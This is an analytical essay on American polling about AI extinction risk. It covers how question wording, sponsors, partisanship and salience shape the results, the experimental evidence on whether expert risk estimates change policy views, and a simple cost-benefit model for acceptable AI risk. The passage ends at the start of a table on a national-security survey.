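In American polls from 2026, 27% of respondents said AI was likely to cause human extinction, 63% called the risk at least "moderate", and 73% said they were concerned about it. Only the 27% measures how many people expect extinction. Pollsters almost never ask the public for a probability, so none of these figures can be compared directly with the researchers' median of 5%.

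### Belief, size, worry and policy

Polls on this subject measure whether people believe the risk exists, how big they think it is, how much it worries them, and what they want done about it. The same person may seem alarmed in one answer and not in another. Suppose Maria thinks AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity. She will say the risk is real but small. She may also say she is "very concerned", because she has two young children, but oppose a pause, because she hopes AI will help cure her father's cancer.

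Asking whether a risk exists reveals little, because anyone who can't rule it out should say yes. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons and blackmail as examples. About 63% said yes. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully say the same. (The question was also about misuse, not about AI escaping control.)

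Politico's poll in September asked about the size of the risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of adults thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant", and 26% called it moderate. These words have no fixed numerical meaning, so one person might call a 5% chance of extinction moderate while another calls it significant.

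The 27% is the share of registered voters who said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct in a poll by the magazine The Argument in May and June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). This fits well with Politico's result, because people who think extinction is likely should include the 17% who chose "almost certain" and perhaps half of those who chose "significant".

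Answers about likelihood also depend on the deadline. In an older YouGov poll, 18% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end, from any cause, within a decade, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. If a poll gives no deadline, each person has to pick one.

Questions about worry are the easiest to mistake for probability estimates. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that in September, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a web forum post about a similar YouGov question, points out that such wording is ambiguous, because some people will take into account how likely they think the event is, while others will report only how bad it would be. Nearly everyone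 thinks extinction would be very bad, so the second reading raises the figure whatever people believe about the odds.

The answer format also affects the results. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title, reported that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked people to tick any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, and only 47% ticked "concerned". Quinnipiac had offered four levels of concern, so someone with mild doubts could easily choose "somewhat concerned". On YouGov's list, the same person might tick "cautious", as 54% did, and leave "concerned" unticked.

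In both of Quinnipiac's polls, 38% of respondents were "very concerned", although the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival. This may be a coincidence, or people may use such questions to express a general feeling about AI and pay little attention to the particular danger.

Policy questions measure what people want, which doesn't depend only on how much danger they see. About eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll by AP-NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story. Someone could agree with that and still think the risk is tiny, because people can want safeguards against unlikely harms.

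News reports often blur these distinctions. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed Quinnipiac's "concerned" to "fear". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also used "fear", though Politico had asked how large the risk was, not how people felt about it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) used a stronger word for the same poll, but the answers don't show that the 26% who called the risk moderate were terrified.

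### How wording changes support for restraint

Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce the largest majorities. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors AI regulation, asked likely voters whether they agreed with three statements. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, particularly on subjects they haven't thought about, and these statements didn't mention any downsides.

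The third statement, which 84% agreed with, combined the claim that the risk of losing control of AI is serious with the claim that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Someone who takes the risk seriously but wants the states to handle it can't answer accurately, so the 84% isn't a reliable measure of how many people think the risk is serious.

AIPI also asked people to choose between two policies. One was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The result depended heavily on the alternative to the ban.

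| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A campaigner for a ban could report that 63% of voters want one, while an opponent could report that only 21% do. AIPI interprets the 63% mostly as a rejection of having no rules. Support for a ban on local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included safety rules.

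The ban that 21% chose is quite similar to the statement that 82% agreed with, since both would stop companies from building more powerful AI until somebody shows it is safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% agreed with the statement but preferred standards to the ban (82 + 66 − 100 = 48). They could consistently hold both views if they think that AI smarter than humans is a long way off, or that good standards would include proof of control. But a legislator who read only the 82% figure would badly overestimate support for a ban.

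Support for a pause also depends on what other options a poll offers. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until companies prove AI is safe. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down.

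Support for a pause probably did not halve in under a year, though these three figures might suggest it did. Some people who would rather slow down will choose a pause when the only other option is to carry on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's two groups add up to 77% for slowing or stopping. That is a fair summary of public opinion, but it doesn't mean 77% would support a bill to stop AI development.

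Pollsters sometimes mention a drawback of a policy to see whether people still support it. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favor. However, slower development isn't a drawback to people who already want it. In AP-NORC's poll the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

The risk of falling behind China is a more serious objection, since people in Washington often cite it to argue against restraint. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that made voters choose, about eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of China. AP-NORC didn't force a choice but found a similar order of priorities, with slightly fewer than half of adults saying that competing with China was highly important. Both results suggest that the argument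 persuades fewer voters than politicians assume. Neither shows what voters would think after months of advertisements about Chinese AI weapons, or whether voters would accept a smaller pension fund in exchange for slower AI.

Even a "not sure" option can change what a result means. In February, 63% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll picked a speed. Among people in Pew's poll who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" (63 out of 84), so the similar headline figures come from different distributions of opinion.

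### Who pays for the poll

Advocacy groups have an obvious interest in finding that the public agrees with them. Their samples also tend to be cheaper. AIPI recruited people through online panels that anyone can join, while Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers and AP-NORC draws on a panel that it recruits at random. These are the main polls of 2026:

| Poll | Kind of sponsor | Dates | Who answered |
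|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | University | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults |
| The Argument | Magazine | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters |
| AIPI | Think tank that favors regulation | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters |
| Politico and Public First | News outlet | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults |
| CBS News | News outlet | Published September 18 | Adults |
| AP-NORC | News agency and university | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults |
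| Quinnipiac, September | University | Published September 30 | Adults |

The advocates' polls do not consistently show more support than other polls on similar questions. When Demand Progress asked whether companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them", 76% said yes. AIPI found 71% in favor of mandatory testing before release. Quinnipiac, a university with no stake in the answer, found more support than either, with 86% in favor of independent standards. Demand Progress's figure may be lower partly because it offered "unsure" as an answer, which 12% chose.

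AIPI and Pew both asked in June whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI, which allows a closer comparison. AIPI found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were. Because the samples and wording differ slightly, the two results are about as close as could be expected.

Sponsors seem to have more influence over which questions get asked and how the results are presented. AIPI says it paired each option with its strongest objection. But in the question where respondents chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. An opponent of regulation would probably have mentioned new medicines and small businesses, as AIPI does elsewhere in its report.

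AIPI also claims in a chart heading that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. The chart omits two measures that fell short of that level in AIPI's own results. Government-led safety standards had the support of 61% of Republicans, and coordinating standards with allies had 49%. Readers can catch the omission because AIPI published all of its results, which not every sponsor does. An online poll of likely voters from September, *Trump and AI* (2026), found that 76% put safety ahead of innovation, but its results sheet names no sponsor.

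### Changes over time, and divisions between groups

Quinnipiac found 80% of respondents "concerned" in March 2026 and 73% in September, but it asked different questions, so the figures don't show that concern fell. On a question it did repeat, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then changed little, to 53% in September.

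Pew's question goes back further. In 2021, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase had happened by 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and the figure has hardly changed since. The dramatic advances of the following three years don't seem to have increased the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited, but the question can't show whether people who were already concerned became more so.

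YouGov has repeatedly asked about extinction itself. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 43% of adults were very or somewhat concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Concern has not risen steadily since then, and YouGov (2025) reported an increase from a March 2025 reading. The larger change is among liberals, 42% of whom were concerned in 2023 and 61% by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, the share was 45% in 2023 and 44% by September 2026.

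So nearly all the net increase since 2023 came from people on the left, and the question now divides Americans politically, which it hardly did before. The poll can't show why. Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and promoted AI as an economic priority, so some conservatives may have followed him while some liberals reacted against him. Liberals may also have come to distrust the owners of AI companies for other reasons. If the warnings from scientists and company heads had persuaded everyone equally, conservatives' concern would have risen too.

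Other polls fit this pattern, though they used different questions. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a gap of 22 points in AP-NORC's late September poll, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans calling the pace too fast. Between the two polls, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump pushed back. That may have widened the gap, but the change of pollster could also explain the difference.

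The partisan divide is also larger when polls measure how strongly people feel, rather than only which side they take. AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible", and they were on its off-switch statement, which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed with. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were *very* concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Most Republicans favor safety rules too, but fewer of them feel strongly about the danger, and people call their representatives when they feel strongly.

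Differences between age groups are much less clear. AIPI found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and older, and Quinnipiac's March poll found little difference between generations. An article that says the young or the old are more afraid of AI is probably relying on a single poll.

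All these polls are of Americans, who seem unusually worried about AI. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The median was 34%, and South Korea had the lowest figure, 16%. The United Kingdom fell between South Korea and the United States. The question was about daily life, so it didn't measure how many people in other democracies fear losing control of AI. An American majority for slowing down is therefore poor evidence that voters in Britain or South Korea would back a treaty to do the same.

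### Why majority support may not move legislators

Most Americans say loss of control of AI worries them when pollsters ask about it alone, but it usually comes second when people are asked to compare it with other dangers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The other two-thirds don't necessarily dismiss rogue agents, since 73% in the same poll were concerned about AI threatening human survival. But a campaign about criminals and dictators with powerful AI would start with a larger audience than one about machines that disobey.

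Voters also worry about AI's effect on jobs. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that, when asked whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worries them more, voters lean toward economic disruption. In an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration. In the same poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

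Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or rank their concerns, as distinct from their opinion on it. The Argument measured both and found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

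Judging by these figures, expecting extinction hardly affects how voters rank AI as an issue. About 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because of rounding, the true share in the first group could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, roughly nine in ten people who said AI will probably end humanity named two other issues as more important.

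The Argument's title is a bit unfair in saying these voters "don't care". Someone who can't pay the rent may rank AI third, behind prices and health care. Others may think nothing can stop AI, so voting on it is pointless. Some probably don't take what they told the pollster as seriously as they take their rent, much like the researchers who give extinction a 5% chance and rarely think about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about AI for years, said in response to the Reuters poll that AI isn't most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be.

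A legislator can safely ignore a large majority on an issue of low salience. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 800 favor strict AI safety standards and 200 oppose them. Only 20 of the supporters care enough to change their vote over the issue, but 30 of the opponents do, because they work for a company that the standards would hurt. A legislator who backs the standards gains 20 votes and loses 30. The poll showing 80% support is accurate, but it gives her no reason to act. Donors and lobbyists add to the pressure against the standards, since the affected companies follow a bill closely while most voters never hear of it.

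Voters who do care about AI also have trouble deciding whom to reward. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. When *Trump and AI* let likely voters say they were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, 29% of all respondents and 42% of Republicans did so.

How much voters care about an issue can change faster than their opinion of it. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis will make voters care about AI in the same way. In AIPI's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important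 political issue, but that doesn't show that AI will decide their own votes.

Data centers have already made AI a local issue in many places. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community and 24% were in favor. Among the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. A politician can therefore respond to public anger about AI by opposing a data center and promising lower power bills, without doing anything about loss of control.

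## Whether hearing an estimate changes policy views

Campaigners who tell voters that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction are counting on voters to learn what experts think, then revise their own estimate of the danger, and then support stricter policies.

People may hear an estimate without changing their policy views, for several reasons. Suppose Carla hears the 5% estimate on the radio. She may doubt that it represents most experts. She may accept that it does but keep her own view because she thinks nobody can know the risk. Or she may raise her own estimate from 1% to 4% and still oppose a pause because she expects China to continue developing AI anyway.

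Surveys can't show whether hearing an estimate changes policy views, even when they find that people who fear AI are more likely to want regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI. But distrust of technology companies may lead someone both to fear AI and to want rules. Others may pick a policy first and then adopt an estimate that justifies it. Poll trends can't settle the question either, because many other things changed while warnings about AI spread.

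Research on vaccines shows that such a correlation can be misleading. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, surveyed 699 Polish adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who thought more medical scientists considered the vaccines safe were much more likely to support rules such as vaccine certificates for concerts (a correlation of 0.65). In two experiments, the researchers then told randomly chosen people that scientists agreed on safety. Those people raised their estimate of the agreement, and the change lasted at least a week, but their attitudes and intentions didn't change significantly. With about 1,660 people in total, the experiments were large enough to detect an effect as strong as the correlation suggested, though they could have missed a very small one.

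### The gateway belief model

The best-tested account of how hearing expert opinion changes policy views comes from climate research. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed that how much people think scientists agree is a "gateway" to their other beliefs about climate change. In their model, someone who learns that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change becomes more convinced that it is real and caused by humans, then worries more and wants more action.

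They tested this on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions at the start and end of a survey. People who saw a message about the consensus raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points more than a control group did. Each later step was much weaker. For example, each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with a 0.15-point rise in the belief that humans are responsible, and each extra point of that belief was associated with a 0.08-point rise in support for action. Across all the routes in the model, the message raised support for action by about half a point on a 100-point scale.

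*The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (Kahan, 2017) reanalyzed the data and objected that support for action did not differ significantly between people who saw a message and people who didn't. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, by van der Linden and colleagues, replied that the message affected support indirectly, by changing beliefs. The two claims are compatible, because a direct comparison of groups this size would easily miss a difference of half a point.

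The evidence for the indirect effect is weaker than it sounds, however, because the researchers randomized only who saw the message. The later steps rest on correlations between changes in people's answers, and participants who guess what the researchers want may raise all their answers at once. Campaigners also care mainly about the total effect on support.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans in *The Gateway Belief Model* (2019), and hid its purpose by including questions about the Apple Watch and *Star Wars*. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested a similar message on another 10,527 people, some of whom saw a longer version, in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). The table gives the effects of the basic message in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person.

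| Outcome | US, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If one person were picked at random from each group in the American study, the one who saw the message would have the larger increase in perceived agreement about 73% of the time. For support for action, the figure is about 52.5%, barely above chance. The question about support was also an easy one, because it asked whether people should do more or less to reduce climate change without mentioning a law or a price.

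In the 27-country test, the evidence slightly favored no effect on support. Participants already had a fairly accurate idea of scientific agreement (about 85% on average), which left less to correct. The longer message, which added that 88% of experts call climate change a crisis, didn't increase support either. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) gave some of their 1,048 participants a news article that included the consensus, and it changed only what people thought scientists believed.

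The most useful comparison for AI is an experiment in which people gave probabilities and could spend real money. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) told one group the exact share of climate scientists who agreed with various statements. On average, this raised people's probability that global warming was under way by 6 points and their probability that humans were accelerating it by 5 points. A vaguer message about an "overwhelming majority" of scientists changed neither probability.

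The exact figures didn't change views on policy, even though one was about policy. Participants read that only 9% of the scientists saw no need for immediate decisions, while people in the control group guessed 32%. Participants could also pledge part of a possible $50 prize to an energy-saving charity, and those who had read the figures pledged about 78 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deryugina and Shurchkov suggest that people may trust climate scientists on the facts but not on what to do, which also depends on costs and values.

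The same pattern appears in more recent work. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which newspaper articles raised climate skeptics' belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that combined this belief with policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, mostly because of the change in belief.

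*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found a significant increase in support for action, as the model predicts. Van der Linden is one of its authors, though he also helped run the 27-country test that found almost no effect. A consensus message probably raises support, at least in the United States, but by so little that only very large studies can detect it. One sentence in a survey is a weak treatment, and van der Linden and colleagues expect repeated messages from trusted people to have a larger effect. Outside the laboratory, though, opponents would also repeat their own messages.

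### When experts disagree

AI campaigners have no figure comparable to the 97% of climate scientists who accept that humans are causing global warming. Most people guess too low for the climate figure, so hearing it moves nearly everyone in the same direction. The 5% figure for AI is the median of a very wide range of expert estimates, and many members of the public start with a higher estimate, which hearing the figure could lower.

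Hearing an expert estimate can reduce average concern. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 30%. Both hear that experts say 5%, and both move halfway toward it. Anna is now at 3% and Bob at 17.5%, so their average has fallen from 15.5% to about 10%. Their views are closer together, but a campaigner who cited the estimate to alarm them would have lowered their average concern.

Opponents of a policy can also truthfully cite expert disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that even slight dissent among scientists can weaken public support for a policy. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes studies in which news reports that gave skeptics too much space lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement. Those reports mislead people about climate science, but an accurate report on AI has to mention the dissent,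 and anyone who disputes the researchers' 5% can quote the superforecasters' 0.38%.

People who hear an estimate may also doubt that it represents the whole field. In Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment, 65% of those who saw the climate figures thought the figures did not accurately represent the views of all knowledgeable scientists. That doubt would be more reasonable for a survey of AI researchers in which 85% of those invited didn't respond.

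A consensus message about AI might still change people's views if it reported something experts do agree on, but not necessarily toward restraint. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the gateway model to beneficial uses of AI, and in two experiments consensus messages increased support for the technology.

### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study from March 2026, may appear to show that hearing about AI risk changes people's minds. It surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions for another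 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people (54) didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

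Newcomers changed their minds most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The overall gradient is more convincing. A simple explanation is that people who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again. Before the talk, the more familiar attendees were no more worried than the others, unlike the more familiar respondents in Field's survey. But the organizers asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before the talk.

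The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net change of two people. Only six attendees hadn't agreed at the start, so there were few left to persuade. The share who *strongly* agreed, which is more informative, rose from 73% to 85%. But this audience was unusual. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may be easier to persuade than others, or their views may have less room to change.

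The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much would have changed without the talk. In the 2019 climate experiment, people who saw the consensus message became more worried by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but worry also rose by 0.18 points in the control group, who had only sorted some words. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the message with nearly three times its real effect. The Harvard attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and those he failed to convince may have left without answering the second survey.

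Even without its flaws, the Harvard study would have only partly tested whether hearing an estimate changes policy views. The audience heard an hour of argument rather than an expert estimate. Nobody asked whether they would support a particular law, and people can call something a global priority without giving anything up.

### Randomized tests of messages about AI

The largest experiments on AI messages tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, as critics often say, not whether estimates change policy views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports these experiments on 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some saw five headlines about existential risk, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none.

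In the first study, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A later study found a similar increase of 0.25. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall, and it stayed higher than concern about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence that talk of existential risk doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but points out that it could still distract regulators and funders.

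These experiments support the idea that messages about AI risk can change beliefs, but they varied the subject of the headlines, not the size of an expert estimate. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies. Their article's main text doesn't report those results, but the data are public, so anyone could check whether the headlines that raised concern also raised support for regulation.

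AI Impacts came closer to testing the effect of hearing an expert estimate. In 2024, it asked about 500 Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them one of ten arguments or a control text, and asked again. Its report *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* says that 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. Campaigners whose opponents can reply should expect results closer to those of the earlier round.

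The argument from expert opinion did worst. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the argument is that the median members of expert groups often give extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of, for example, 0.4% to 5%. Before reading anything, participants gave a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%. One reader of the results suggested that people had simply moved toward the lower number, as Bob does in the example above.

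That explanation is plausible, but the test is too small to confirm it. With 500 people split among eleven texts, each text had only about 45 readers. The control text, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music, raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling. The poll, which AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy", didn't ask about policy.

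In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction because concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the most effective campaign for AI regulation might not mention expert estimates of extinction risk. It might also build support for different laws, since a voter worried about losing a job may want retraining or a tax on automation rather than limits on superintelligence.

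In a pilot study on international cooperation, some of the 42 participants imagined a crisis in which China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI system. This group then gave somewhat higher chances of US–China agreements on AI than the others did. The study measured what participants expected governments to do, not what they wanted governments to do.

### An experiment that would test the whole chain

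No study seems to have randomly assigned people to hear different expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe and then measured their support for policies. Such an experiment would not be hard to design and would not require deception. One group could see the AI researchers' median from 2023 (5%), another their mean (about 16%), and a third the median along with the spread of answers. The source would be the same for every group, so differences in their support for policies would come from the numbers.

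A control group should see an unrelated percentage, because people who have just read a number tend to give answers close to it, whether or not they have learned anything. Everyone would then say what they think experts believe, give their own estimate, and choose between policies. If people who saw 16% gave higher estimates of their own than people who saw 5%, but supported the same policies, then raising people's estimates would not have changed their policy views. If people who saw 5% were less worried than the control group, campaigners would have a reason to stop quoting that figure.

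The policy question should include a drawback, since most Americans already support AI safety rules when a poll mentions none. Participants could choose between faster medical advances and a two-year pause, or decide how much of a real cash prize to give to a group that campaigns for or against AI regulation. Researchers should ask again several months later. Deryugina and Shurchkov did so after six months, but only 747 of their 1,300 respondents finished the second survey, too few to show whether the effect had lasted.

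The main obstacle to testing whether hearing an estimate changes policy views is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on policy support as large as the one in the 2019 climate experiment, a study would need about 1,900 people in each of four groups, or roughly 7,700 in all. If people dropped out at the same rate as in Deryugina and Shurchkov's study, about 13,500 would have to start. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the 27-country test would take about 39,000 people per group, and an effect that small would hardly matter to a campaign.

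## From a probability to a decision: how much risk is acceptable

To decide whether to vote for a pause, a legislator who accepts that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe also needs to judge what society would give up by pausing, how much of the danger the pause would remove, and how bad the catastrophe would be. Two legislators can therefore vote the same way or opposite ways, whether they agree on the probability or differ by a factor of four.

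### When a policy is worth its cost

Suppose a safety policy costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that would do *L* of damage. If the chance of catastrophe without the policy is *p*, the policy lowers it by *p* × *r*, so its expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*. The policy is worth having when that benefit exceeds its cost:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The fraction on the right is the acceptable-risk threshold for this policy, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a government should go ahead without it. If the policy costs $0.5 trillion and removes 20% of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.2 × 100), or 2.5%.

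A minister whose estimate rises from 1% to 5% should start supporting this policy, because its expected benefit rises from $0.2 trillion to $1 trillion. A further rise to 20% would increase the expected benefit to $4 trillion but wouldn't change her decision, so she doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 5% or 20%.

It wouldn't be a waste if she also had a stricter option. Suppose a second policy costs $4.5 trillion and removes 60% of the risk. The table shows the expected benefit of each policy minus its cost, in trillions of dollars.

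| Chance of catastrophe | Cheap policy | Strict policy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.3 | −3.9 | Neither |
| 5% | +0.5 | −1.5 | Cheap |
| 20% | +3.5 | +7.5 | Strict |

The strict policy costs $4 trillion more than the cheap one and removes another 40% of the risk, so it is the better choice if the probability is above 4 / (0.4 × 100), or 10%. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%. The cheap policy is better than doing nothing at either figure, but the strict policy is better than the cheap one only at the mean.

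The *p* in the rule is the risk without the policy. Someone who puts the risk at 2% because they expect strict laws, but would put it at 10% without them, should use 10% when voting on those laws.

People can also agree on *p* and disagree about *L*. A loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, might be a reasonable figure for a disaster that humanity recovers from, but it is far too low for extinction. Counting 8 billion lives at just $1 million each gives $8,000 trillion, which lowers the threshold for the cheap policy to about 0.03%.

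A tenfold error in *r*, the share of the risk a policy removes, matters as much as a tenfold error in the estimate of the danger. If the cheap policy removes 2% of the risk instead of 20%, its threshold rises from 2.5% to 25%. Yet surveys ask about the danger much more often than about how well policies work.

### A survey that asked for the limit as well

Most surveys of AI risk ask how likely a catastrophe is, not how much risk people would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked both in a survey reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). IST invited 350 people through professional networks and suggestions from other participants. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 of them completed the survey, 16 in an interview and the rest online. It had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and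 paid $150.

About 87% of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. But 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they weren't typical security officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

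The table paraphrases the questions about timelines, loss of control and catastrophe.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
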